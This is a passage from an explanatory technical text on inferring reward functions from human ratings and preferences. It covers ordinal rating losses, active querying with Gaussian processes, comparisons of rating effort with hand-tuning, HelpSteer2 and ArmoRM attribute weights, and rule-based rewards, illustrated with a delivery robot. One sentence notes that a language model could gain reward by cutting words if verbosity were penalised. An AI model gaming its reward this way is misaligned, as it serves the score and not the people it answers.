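The product of the two brackets is negative only when R lies between the boundaries, so the category that contains R gets the highest probability. The number k expresses how consistent the rater is. A low k spreads the probability over several categories, and a high k concentrates it on one. Training adjusts the network to minimise

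Loss = −Σ log Q(the category the expert chose)

In the delivery robot example, this loss can favor the wrong weights. Suppose the expert calls A good, B and C acceptable, and D bad. With the correct weights of 0.5 per minute and 2 per jolt, the rescaled totals are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the boundaries lie at 1/6 and 5/6. With k at 30, each run gets a probability of about 98% for its own category, and the loss is 0.062. With weights of 0.75 per minute and 1.5 per jolt, a jolt is worth two minutes instead of the correct four. The predicted rewards become 10, 7, 7 and 4, yet the loss falls to 0.022.

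This happens because the loss tends to be lower when runs in the same category have similar rewards near the category's midpoint. The expert thought run B was two points better than run C but rated both "acceptable", so the ratings do not record the difference. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not try to distinguish between runs in the same category, so it may learn a less refined reward than a method based on pairwise choices. They also compared the two methods in a user study.

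More categories preserve more of the differences, up to a point. One of the researchers rated a simulated running robot using two to eight categories, three times for each number of categories. The method worked better with three to seven categories than with two or eight. The researchers suggest that when there are too many categories, a rater can't attach a clear meaning to each one. They also warn that ratings are often spread unevenly across the categories.

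An engineer who uses ratings to avoid tuning the weights by hand may have to tune the method's own settings instead. Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tested several of these settings with simulated ratings in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On a four-legged robot, with six rating categories, raising k from 0.1 to 1 increased the average result from 228 to 478, although results varied widely between repeats. They recommend a k near 1. In another test, changing the network's activation function, which is part of how it computes its output, more than doubled the result.

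### A loss based on ranks

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, drop the boundaries altogether. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the categories. At each training step it draws one rated run from every category, predicts the total reward of each and ranks the totals from 0 upwards. The loss compares these ranks with the category numbers:

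Loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted rank − category)²

Here n is the number of categories. Suppose an untrained network ranks an acceptable run lowest (rank 0), a bad run next (rank 1) and a good run highest (rank 2). Their categories are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. The loss is 0 when the order is right.

Ordinary ranks are awkward for training because they stay constant and then jump, so a small change to the network usually has no effect on the loss. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually. In one example, the totals 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2 and soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

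Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss, which include the expert's own, are exactly those that put every run in a higher category above every run in a lower one. The paper also gives a counterexample in which the expert's own function does not minimize White and colleagues' loss, as happened with the robot above.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- The expert has a fixed reward function and sorts runs by it without error, so that each category covers one range of rewards.
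- The reward model is capable of representing that function.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks. A second theorem relaxes this and allows each soft rank to be off by up to (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), which is about 0.45 for three categories and 0.31 for ten.

The first assumption is the least realistic, so the researchers also analyse noisy ratings. They find the loss is lowest when the predicted rank matches the average rating a run would receive. Occasional mistakes therefore do no lasting harm as long as better runs still get higher ratings on average. Their analysis does not account for how a mistaken rating also changes the category from which the method draws the run.

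Even with perfect ratings, the guarantee concerns the order of the categories, and many different weights can produce the same order. If the expert rates A good, B and C acceptable, and D bad, every pair of positive weights gives the robot a loss of zero, so a jolt could be worth a second or an hour. If she instead uses four categories and puts B above C, a jolt must be worth more than two minutes. If she also places a smooth twelve-minute run above C and a smooth sixteen-minute run below it, a jolt must be worth between three and five minutes. Each such comparison narrows the range but doesn't reduce it to a single value.

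Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the ranking loss ignores how far apart the runs' rewards are, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a good run earns 10 and a bad one 4, so a policy that produces each half the time averages 7. If an acceptable run earns 6, training will favour this policy over one that always produces acceptable runs, but if it earns 9, training will favour the other. The ranking loss is zero in both cases because the order of the runs matches the experts' ratings.

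### How R4 performed

In the benchmark tests, a program rated the runs using each task's built-in reward. The first set of tests used fixed collections of rated runs from three simulated tasks. Agents trained with R4's rewards either learned faster or ended with better results than agents trained with White and colleagues' method. Kharyal and colleagues report p < 0.03 for all three tasks, but their table gives 0.04 for the final result on Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target. Each comparison used five repeats.

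In the second set, the program rated new runs while the agent was learning. This set compared R4 with White and colleagues' method and three methods based on pairwise choices, using six tasks. On four of the tasks, R4's final results were significantly better than those of every other method. On the other two, which involved a four-legged robot, it did about as well as White and colleagues' method. In a separate test, R4 also tolerated noise much better than White and colleagues' method. With 80% of the ratings shifted by one category, R4 did about as well as the older method did with 10% shifted.

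Good training results did not always mean that R4 had recovered the built-in reward. The researchers calculated the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the learned and built-in rewards on three tasks. For the running robot, R4's coefficient was 0.60, while PEBBLE, a method based on pairwise choices, had a coefficient of 0.88. R4's agents still earned more on average, 748 compared with 464 for PEBBLE's. The coefficients came from the runs encountered in training, which may explain part of the gap. R4 had the highest coefficient on the other two tasks.

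The human study had eight participants, seven of whom had a background in computing. Seven participants rated clips of Reacher, and six rated clips of Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. They saw 159 clips of Reacher and 115 of Hopper, and the researchers used 100 randomly chosen ratings per person for each task. Participants chose their own number of categories, could extend the scale if a clip was worse than any they had seen before, and could skip clips they were unsure about. The session took about an hour.

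Participants' ratings differed a great deal. Participants used between 4 and 12 categories, and some put only a single clip into a category. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in rewards. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the built-in reward lacks. It could equally be noise, and the results can't show which explanation is right because the researchers measured success by the built-in reward.

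The researchers trained five reward models from each participant's ratings, and one agent with each model. On Reacher, agents trained with R4 finished with an average return of −27.7, compared with −44.6 for White and colleagues' method. On Hopper, the averages were 1,410 for R4 and 724 for the other method. Both differences were significant (p < 0.006). R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

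Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the first three did not fill in the survey because the researchers introduced it later. The instructions also made the job easier by explaining part of the trade-off, for example that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, and that staying at the target was better than reaching it and leaving. An expert who has to form her own view may find the work harder.

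### When the reward model is a neural network

Least squares gives the engineer two numbers that she can read, question and change. The networks in R4 have one hidden layer of 10 or 100 units, and no single parameter in them gives the points per jolt. They still learn a trade-off, but the engineer has to find it by testing the trained network.

One way is to find runs for which the network predicts the same reward. Suppose it predicts a reward of 6.0 for a ten-minute run with one jolt. The engineer then gives it smooth runs of increasing length until the prediction falls to 6.0. If that happens at fourteen minutes, the jolt lowers the predicted reward as much as four extra minutes do. This is safer than comparing how steeply the reward falls with each feature, since a ranking loss does not fix the spacing of the rewards.

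The engineer has to repeat the test on other trips, because the network's exchange rate may vary. A jolt might count as much as four minutes on a short trip but only one minute on a long one. This difference could reflect the expert's opinion or be an accident of the data. The engineer can also fit a weighted sum to the network's predictions for many runs, using least squares as before. If the weighted sum reproduces them closely, its weights are a fair summary of the network.

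Neither test adds information missing from the ratings. If minutes and jolts rose together in every rated run, the ratings don't establish how the network should score a long, smooth run, and a network trained from a different random start may score it differently. In the experiments with ratings collected during learning, R4 trained three networks and averaged their rewards. An engineer with several networks can compare their exchange rates. If the rates differ widely, she probably needs ratings of other runs.

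The phrase "learnable weights" in this literature can be misleading. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, train one reward model with two losses. The first is White and colleagues' loss for predicting the category, and the second is the squared difference between the predicted reward and a number computed from the rating. The combined loss is

Loss = L₁/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L₂/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

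L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, and training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ along with the network. On six simulated tasks with simulated ratings, combining the losses worked better than using the category loss alone. But both losses use the same overall ratings, so the learned weights balance two ways of fitting those ratings. For fixed losses, the best value of each λ² is the loss itself. If L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 0.1, the losses get weights of 1 and 5, and these weights would be the same whether the expert cared mostly about speed or smoothness.

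## Rating effort compared with tuning effort

Inferring the reward from ratings saves an engineer from adjusting weights by hand, but an expert has to watch runs and rate them. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues tried to limit that work by requesting a rating only when the robot's prediction was uncertain. In a 2015 follow-up, Daniel and colleagues added a second rule for deciding when to ask.

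### Asking only when the prediction is uncertain

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The robot performs a batch of runs with its current policy. In the grasping experiment, a batch was 15 grasps.
2. Software reduces each run to its features, such as the force at each fingertip.
3. A reward model predicts the expert's rating of each run from the ratings she has already given.
4. If the prediction for a promising run is too uncertain, the robot repeats the run in front of the expert, she rates it, and the software refits the model. This step repeats until no run qualifies.
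5. The policy shifts towards runs with higher predicted ratings, and the next round begins.

The expert can't give all her ratings at the start, because an untrained robot produces no good grasps for her to rate. The policy also has to change gradually, or her earlier ratings would soon describe behaviour that the robot no longer shows. The researchers therefore used a training method that limits the size of each policy update.

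The reward model is a Gaussian process. It predicts the rating of a new run from the ratings of similar runs, and the most similar ones count most. For two runs whose features lie a distance d apart, the similarity is

Similarity = θ² × exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

The number θ describes how much ratings vary overall, and ℓ, the length scale, describes how far apart two runs can be before the rating of one reveals little about the other. The prediction μ and its uncertainty σ are then

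μ = kᵀK⁻¹R

σ² = θ² − kᵀK⁻¹k + β

R is the list of ratings so far, with their average subtracted. The list k holds the new run's similarity to each rated run. K is a table of the similarities among the rated runs, with β, the variance of the noise in the expert's ratings, added along its diagonal. The software estimates θ, ℓ and β from the ratings.

Suppose the delivery robot's expert has rated one smooth ten-minute run 2 points above her average. Let θ = 3 points, ℓ = 4 minutes and β = 1, which gives her ratings a noise of 1 point. With one rated run, the formulas reduce to μ = 2k/10 and σ² = 10 − k²/10. For a twelve-minute run, k = 9 × exp(−4/32) = 7.94, so the predicted rating is 1.6 points above her average, with an uncertainty of 1.9 points.

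| New smooth run | Predicted rating, from average | Uncertainty σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | +1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 minutes | +1.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 minutes | +0.1 | 3.2 |

The twenty-minute run is so unlike the rated one that its prediction falls back almost to the average. The robot requests a rating only if

σ / √β > λ

where λ is a threshold that the engineer chooses. Here √β is 1, so the ratio equals σ. At λ = 2, only the twenty-minute run qualifies. At λ = 1.5 the twelve-minute run qualifies too, and at λ = 1.3 the robot could even ask about a second ten-minute run. (An engineer who copies a value of λ should check the formula for σ. The 2014 paper leaves out the final β, which lowers the ratio for the twelve-minute run from 1.9 to 1.6.)

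Being uncertain is not enough, since the expert's time is wasted on runs that are probably bad. An acquisition function therefore nominates one run at a time, and the threshold applies only to that run. Daniel and colleagues compared several such functions on a simulated arm and chose the probability of improvement, which needed the fewest ratings, although its final performance was the lowest by a small margin:

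Probability of improvement = Φ((μ − best − ξ) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, "best" is the value of the best rated run, and ξ is a margin that the engineer sets by hand. If "best" is the predicted 1.8 and ξ is 1, the probabilities for the three runs in the table are 23%, 26% and 20%, so the robot nominates the twelve-minute run. If ξ is 0, the ten-minute run has the highest probability, 50%. The expert has already rated that run, so the robot stops asking for ratings in this round. Stopping there, instead of moving on to the second-best candidate, considerably reduced the number of ratings without lowering final performance.

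### What the threshold costs

The researchers tested λ on a simulated arm with five joints that had to reach a target. In place of the expert, a program calculated a reward of 1,000 minus 100 times the distance to the target, and added noise with a standard deviation of 20. Performance was stable up to λ = 1.3. Raising λ to 1.5 cut the number of ratings by about half with a moderate loss of performance. Performance began to degrade at λ = 2, and changing λ by an order of magnitude made learning fail. Learning curves were similar when a human gave the ratings.

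Using features also reduced the number of ratings needed. The arm's policy had 100 adjustable parameters, but the reward model used only five features. When the researchers fitted a model directly from the 100 parameters to the ratings, they had not found a good solution after 50 ratings.

In another simulated task, they compared ratings with demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do. The arm had to pass through one given point, and the best possible score was about 1,000. Five ratings gave an average score of 995, and five imperfect demonstrations gave 983. With two points to pass through, five demonstrations did better than five ratings (994 compared with 970), but ten ratings were enough to match them.

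### Asking only when the answer would change the policy

A rating can improve the reward model without affecting what the robot does. Suppose the delivery robot has stopped using a muddy path. Learning exactly how much the expert dislikes mud is then of little use, but the probability of improvement has no way of taking this into account. Expected policy divergence, the rule that Daniel and colleagues added in 2015, measures the effect of a rating on the policy:

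EPD = average over possible ratings of KL(policy updated with the rating ‖ policy updated without it)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. For a choice between routes, it is Σ p × ln(p/q), where p and q are a route's probabilities with and without the new rating. The robot requests a rating if the average divergence is at least κ, another threshold.

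For example, suppose that without a new rating the robot would take the smooth route half the time. The software tests two possible ratings of a run, one standard deviation above the prediction and one below. If the higher rating would raise the share of smooth trips to 90% and the lower one would reduce it to 30%, the divergences are 0.37 and 0.08, and their average is 0.23. If the ratings of a second run would only move the share to 52% or 48%, the average is 0.0008. With κ at 0.02, the robot asks for a rating of the first run but not the second.

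On the simulated arm, both rules led to equally good policies. With the probability of improvement, the robot kept requesting ratings after its policy had stopped improving. With expected policy divergence, it stopped requesting them after about 400 runs. On a simulated pendulum, the new rule needed less than half as many ratings and did slightly better.

The researchers then tried the method on a real robot, which had to swing a 10-kilogram pendulum upright by first swinging it the other way. The robot learned this in all three trials, using about eight ratings on average. One feature measured how close the pendulum came to upright, and the other measured its energy. The right amount of energy is difficult to specify in advance, but it was inferred from the expert's ratings.

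### Length scales are not weights

A Gaussian process can have a separate length scale for each feature:

Similarity = θ² × exp(−½ × Σ (difference in feature / its length scale)²)

If the length scale for minutes is 4 and the one for the parcel's colour, coded as a number from 1 to 10, is 1,000, two runs that differ only in colour count as almost identical, so colour has almost no influence on the predictions. This is called automatic relevance determination, and Daniel and colleagues say it is why simple features were enough for complicated tasks. An engineer can also use it to find features that make no difference.

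It is tempting to read a short length scale as a large weight, but a length scale doesn't even show whether the expert likes the feature. The software chooses length scales that maximise

−½ RᵀK⁻¹R − ½ log |K|

Suppose a second expert has exactly the opposite taste and gives 2 points below average wherever the first gives 2 above. Every number in R changes sign, but R appears twice in the formula, so the signs cancel. Both experts get the same length scales, even though one wants a robot that avoids kerbs and the other wants one that seeks them out.

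Length scales can also rank features misleadingly, because they describe how quickly the rating changes direction as a feature varies, more than how far it moves in total. A feature that causes only a small ripple in the ratings can have a shorter length scale than one that steadily lowers them by half a point per minute. To find how many minutes a jolt is worth, the engineer has to look for runs with equal predicted ratings, as she would with a neural network.

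### Six, twelve and twenty-seven ratings

In the main experiment, a five-fingered robot hand had to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. The hand had no camera and no information about the box. The features were the forces at the fingertips, and the expert could give any rating from −1,000 to 1,000. The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials of 150 grasps each. It requested 6 ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, so the expert rated 10% of the grasps overall.

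The third trial took more ratings because a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. The old grasp no longer worked, and the robot's search for a new one produced forces unlike any the expert had rated. This raised the uncertainty, so the robot requested more ratings. A fixed rating schedule would not have adjusted to the failure, and an engineer with a hand-tuned reward might not have noticed it until the end of training.

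For comparison, the researchers wrote a reward that targeted a certain total force across all the fingers. With this reward, the robot learned to pick up the box reliably in two trials and succeeded in 10 of the last 15 attempts in the third, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. The expert could see the box tilt and lower her rating. Certain patterns of force evidently went with a level box, but they would have been hard to write down by hand.

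The researchers call their hand-written reward naive, and they describe no attempt to tune it. The comparison therefore shows that ratings can capture a requirement that a simple formula misses, but not how many rounds of tuning they replace. The robot also learned to grasp a second object, a wooden pestle of similar size, using only the ratings from the first trial. The researchers ran this test once.

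Three conditions kept the number of ratings low. First, the raters were the researchers. Second, they chose the features in advance. If the fingertip forces had been the same for level and tilted grasps, no number of ratings would have taught the robot to keep the box level. Third, they tuned λ in simulation, where a program's ratings took no human effort. For the real hand, however, they used λ = 3, well above the value at which the simulated arm had begun to do worse. The new threshold κ also needed tuning, with values of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.005 for three different tasks.

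### Counting the cost

The two ways of finding a reward have different costs:

Tuning cost = cycles × (attention + training run)

Rating cost = set-up + ratings × time per rating + tuning of the remaining settings

A cycle is one round of trial and error. Attention is the time the engineer spends on each cycle. The training run can also be expressed in engineer time, for example by comparing the cost of the computer or robot with her salary. Set-up includes choosing the features, building a screen for the ratings and instructing the expert. The remaining settings, which include λ and those of the training algorithm, also take cycles to tune.

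The numbers in this example are invented. The delivery robot's engineer spends 30 minutes on each tuning cycle and counts the training run as another 10, for a total of 40. She expects to need five cycles for each ratio between weights, and two objectives have only one ratio. Rating would take 180 minutes to set up, plus two cycles, or 80 minutes, for the remaining settings. The expert would also give 40 ratings per objective at one minute each, which adds another 80 minutes. The total for rating is 340 minutes, the equivalent of 8.5 tuning cycles, so she should tune by hand.

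| Objectives | Tuning by hand | Ratings of 1 minute | Ratings of 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 minutes | 340 minutes | 660 minutes |
| 3 | 400 minutes | 380 minutes | 860 minutes |
| 5 | 800 minutes | 460 minutes | 1,260 minutes |

With one-minute ratings, rating takes less time than tuning once there are three objectives. With five-minute ratings, rating always takes longer, because it takes longer to begin with and each additional objective adds 200 minutes to both methods. The expert may well need five minutes per rating if she has to watch a ten-minute delivery at double speed. Adding objectives favors rating only if the ratings for one more weight take less time than the tuning cycles for one more weight.

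The table assumes that the engineer can set one ratio at a time. If changing one weight means the others have to be reset, she may have to try combinations, and five values for each of four ratios make 625 combinations. At 10 minutes each, running them all takes 6,250 minutes of computer time, even if she looks at none of the results.

The assumption about ratings is also rough. When features are uncorrelated, every rating provides information about all the weights, so 80 ratings might be enough for five objectives as well as for two. The expert would need to give more ratings if the features are correlated, or if they find five objectives harder to judge together than two.

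Rating can take less effort than tuning when training is expensive. If a training run counts as 70 minutes instead of 10, tuning two weights totals 500 minutes and rating totals 460. For the simulated human bodies described earlier, the delay may matter more than the price. But an expert who must rate runs during training has to be available whenever a rating is needed, and the formula leaves out the time she spends waiting.

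Asking for fewer ratings saves much time only if rating takes up a large part of the total. Halving the number of ratings in the two-objective example saves 40 of 340 minutes when each rating takes one minute, and 200 of 660 when each takes five. At a minute each, all 45 ratings in the grasping experiment would have taken 45 minutes, probably much less than the researchers spent on the features, the software and λ.

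### The backflip

The best-known comparison of the two efforts is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person repeatedly watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while the robot trained on the network's predictions.

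The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 choices, which took less than an hour. That is under four seconds per choice, consistent with the average of three to five seconds for the contractors who judged clips in the same paper's other experiments. Meanwhile, the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

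OpenAI also reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand:

Reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward slide)

The robot trained with this formula managed the flip, but the researchers thought it was much less elegant. So the human feedback took less than half the time and gave a better result. This is only one trick, though, and the same team supplied the feedback, wrote the formula and judged the flips. The hour of feedback also doesn't include the work of building the system. The researchers could reuse settings from their earlier experiments, but a team starting from nothing would have to count the work of finding them as set-up.

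For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 choices took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of training cost about $25 in computing. The human feedback therefore cost about as much as one and a half training runs, and they concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of choices further. This conclusion depends on the wage, since a specialist paid $100 an hour would have cost $500, or as much as 20 training runs.

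The 900 choices for the backflip and the 6 to 27 ratings for the grasps are hard to compare, because the grasping robot had a few well-chosen features and the backflipping robot's network had none designed for the purpose. The number of judgements also doesn't indicate how long they take. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier studies but used less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short.

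Later experiments show a similar range. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a double backflip from 300 human choices, using a reward model that considers earlier steps and can therefore track the rotations. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sessions for two simple balancing tasks lasted 1 to 1.5 hours per person, including instructions and practice. The sessions run by Kharyal and colleagues took about an hour. Participants in the user study by White and colleagues gave about 14 ratings a minute.

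Tuning effort has been measured less often than rating effort. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study spent about 15 minutes on each reward function, and those in the Lunar Lander study never trained an agent. None of these experiments had one group tune and another rate for the same task while recording all the hours spent, so engineers have to work out the break-even point from their own estimates.

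### Choosing the runs to rate

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks and showed people the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

Many newer methods estimate how much the answer to a question would reveal about the reward:

Information = H(expected answer) − average of H(answer if a given reward is correct)

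H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. Suppose the delivery robot's expert considers a jolt as bad as either two or six extra minutes, with equal probability, and always answers correctly. The engineer could ask her to choose between a ten-minute run with one jolt and a smooth fourteen-minute run. She will choose the run with the jolt if a jolt is as bad as two extra minutes and the smooth run if it is as bad as six, so the engineer learns which value is right and gains 1 bit of information. If the smooth run takes eleven minutes, she will choose it in both cases, and the engineer learns nothing.

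The second term of the formula excludes questions that are merely difficult. If two runs look so alike that the expert would have to guess regardless of her preferences, both terms are 1 bit and the information is zero.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested this rule for devices such as exoskeletons, where a person has to try each setting before judging it. Their 30 simulated users cared about eight outcomes and compared each new setting with the previous one. Predicting a user's choices with no more than 10% errors took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with the information rule and 413 with their own method. Their method also considers how well the software can predict a setting's outcomes, since an informative comparison is useless if the device can't produce it.

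At two minutes per comparison, their method saves 18.2 hours compared with choosing questions at random. It still takes almost 14 hours, which few users would accept. When the test left out pairs with nearly equal rewards, the method needed only about 50 comparisons, or 100 minutes. An engineer may therefore save more time by deciding how precise the reward has to be than by improving the choice of questions.

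The information rule lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and it was worse than random at the highest number tested. Park and Collins suggest that the rule tended to select from regions where the candidate rewards differ only because there is little data.

They also tested the choice of features and of reward model. Leaving out an outcome that users cared about sharply increased the errors, whereas adding an irrelevant one did modest harm, so it is usually better to keep a plausible feature when in doubt. A weighted sum never got the error rate down to 10%, but a Gaussian process did. That result is partly due to the test's design, because the simulated users' rewards were drawn from Gaussian processes and had curves that no weighted sum can follow. The method has not yet been tested with real users.

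Other researchers have changed what the question is meant to reveal. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops the idea behind expected policy divergence. It generates several plausible rewards, finds a good policy for each and asks the questions that best help identify the optimal policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes the information rule practical for neural networks, where generating a range of plausible rewards is otherwise hard.

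*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) goes further by directing the person's attention to particular features. The engineer might tell the delivery robot's expert to consider only jolts and time in one comparison and ignore noise. The method then leaves noise out when it interprets her answer. This could make each judgement easier, provided she does ignore the features she is told to.

Random selection remains hard to beat in some tasks. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, studied which situations to label with rewards when only some can be labelled. In a task with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, labelling half the situations at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1, while favouring the most frequently visited ones gave 0.2. The robot rarely went through the passage in the existing data, so labelling by frequency tended to miss it. But in a task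 with a path beside a cliff, random labelling did much worse than a method that favoured situations the current policy visits, with an average return of −1,236 compared with −87.

Chaudhari and colleagues also worked out which labels would have been best in hindsight. These were labels along the best path, labels near it that help the robot recover from a mistake, and labels for traps and other heavily penalised situations, which were worth labelling even when the budget was small. For the delivery robot, this suggests first showing the expert a good delivery, one that went slightly wrong and recovered, and one that ended in the pond, and only then asking her to compare a fourteen-minute delivery with a fifteen-minute one.

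## Scoring each objective separately and fitting the weights

Some developers find the weights in two stages. First, raters or a trained model give every run a component score for each objective. Then an engineer fits the weights so that the weighted sum of these scores agrees with overall judgements of the same runs.

### The fitting step

The delivery robot's brisk run scored 8 for speed and 7 for smoothness, and its slow run scored 6 and 10. A laboratory that ships blood samples gives the two runs overall ratings of 7.2 and 9.2. If a is the weight on speed and b the weight on smoothness, then

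8a + 7b = 7.2

6a + 10b = 9.2

The solution is a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. A second customer, a sandwich shop, rates the same runs 7.8 and 6.8. The engineer reuses the component scores and gets weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With more runs than weights, the equations rarely have an exact solution, so she uses least squares.

Overall judgements often take the form of choices between two runs. The engineer then looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable:

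P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wᵢ × (score i of A − score i of B)))

The slow run scores two points lower than the brisk one on speed and three points higher on smoothness. With weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on smoothness, its total score is 2 points higher, and the predicted probability that the laboratory chooses it is 88%. With weights of 0.5 each, the probability is 62%. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits weights this way when people's choices may contain errors. When the choices contain no errors, it uses linear programming to find weights that satisfy all of them. The laboratory's choice of the slow run then requires only that three times the smoothness weight be greater than twice the speed weight.

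### HelpSteer2 and the weight on verbosity

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had about 1,000 people rate responses written mostly by language models. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers discarded about half of the ratings and kept 21,362 responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the remaining raters was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence.

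The researchers then trained two reward models to predict the five scores, starting from language models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. They used these weights to combine the scores:

| Attribute | 70B model | 340B model | 70B model, as training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | none |
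| Verbosity | −0.4 | −0.33 | none |

(The paper prints the larger model's weight on helpfulness as "0, 3", presumably a slip for 0.3.)

The researchers searched for the weights, apparently using RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They also used RewardBench to report the models' accuracy, 88.8% and 92.0%. Five weights can't encode 2,985 separate choices, but the search can still fit them to the length of the responses the benchmark marks as preferred, so these scores may be slightly too high.

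The weights therefore don't describe the raters' trade-offs. The raters did give an overall judgement, because their instructions defined helpfulness as an "overall quality rating". An engineer could have fitted weights that predict helpfulness from the other four scores. The prediction would have depended mostly on correctness, which had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness.

Verbosity can have a negative weight because its scale runs from succinct to verbose, and neither end is better by definition. With a weight of −0.4, two extra points of verbosity lower the reward by 0.8 when the other four scores are equal, which is as much as one extra point of correctness raises it. But if a response scores two points higher on both verbosity and complexity, its reward rises by 0.3 in total, so the formula does not penalise long answers in general.

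Wang, Dong and colleagues left out complexity and verbosity when they used the weighted sum as a training reward. If verbosity were penalized, a language model could gain reward by cutting words, whatever the question. After training with PPO, responses averaged 1,497 characters, compared with 1,514 before. The researchers also tried a method without weights, in which they trained a model to write responses with requested scores, then requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 for complexity and verbosity. Unlike a single weight, a target score can reflect that an answer may be too short or too long.

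*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five attributes, with the language model GPT-5.4 as the rater. The reward for answer quality is the unweighted average of the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores. The model being trained also has to predict its complexity and verbosity scores, but it is not rewarded for raising or lowering them.

### A gate that sets weights for each prompt

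Fixed weights treat every prompt alike. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily trigger an unsafe answer and much less when it asks for help with mathematics. They trained their reward model, ArmoRM, on ratings from eight datasets to predict 19 component scores. A second network, the gate, takes the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They trained the gate on ten datasets of paired responses so that the preferred response in each pair would get the higher weighted sum.

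For the delivery robot, the prompt would be the order form. If the form lists blood samples, the gate could set the weights to 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for smoothness, and the slow run would win by 9.2 to 7.2. If it lists sandwiches, the gate could reverse the weights, and the brisk run would win by 7.8 to 6.8. Any fixed pair of weights ranks the two runs the same way for both customers, so the ranking is wrong for one of them.

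Most of ArmoRM's component scores rise with verbosity, and weights that are never negative cannot offset this. The researchers therefore correct each score before applying the weights:

Corrected score i = score i − λᵢ × verbosity score

They choose each λ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. This gives verbosity a negative weight in the final reward. Suppose the gate gives 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to correctness, and their λs are 0.5 and 0.3. The weight on verbosity is then −(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3), or −0.44. An engineer who looks only at the gate's output will not see this weight.

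ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the single-score reward model the researchers built it from scored 83.6. The 340B HelpSteer2 model, which is more than 40 times as large as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. These averages include a fifth group of tests that Wang, Dong and colleagues left out. The comparison includes no version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the gate rather than the component scores or the extra data.

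Later researchers have reused the component scores without the original weights. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines pairs of ArmoRM's scores at equal weight to create training preferences, then tests the resulting models on objectives left out of training. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to define many targets and tests how well a model can be steered towards each. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same features for everyone but lets the weights vary by person, and a model infers a new person's weights from a few of her past choices.

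### Weights fitted to written rules

The overall judgements in the second stage can come from rules instead of raters. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from OpenAI in which researchers write rules that rank the responses. If a chatbot should refuse a request, for example, a refusal with a short apology ranks above a judgemental refusal, and a response with the forbidden content ranks last.

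A language model supplies the component scores by answering yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologises or criticises the user. The probability of a yes is the score. The method also calculates the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. In total, there are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse firmly or decline with sympathy. The full reward is

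Total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ × feature i

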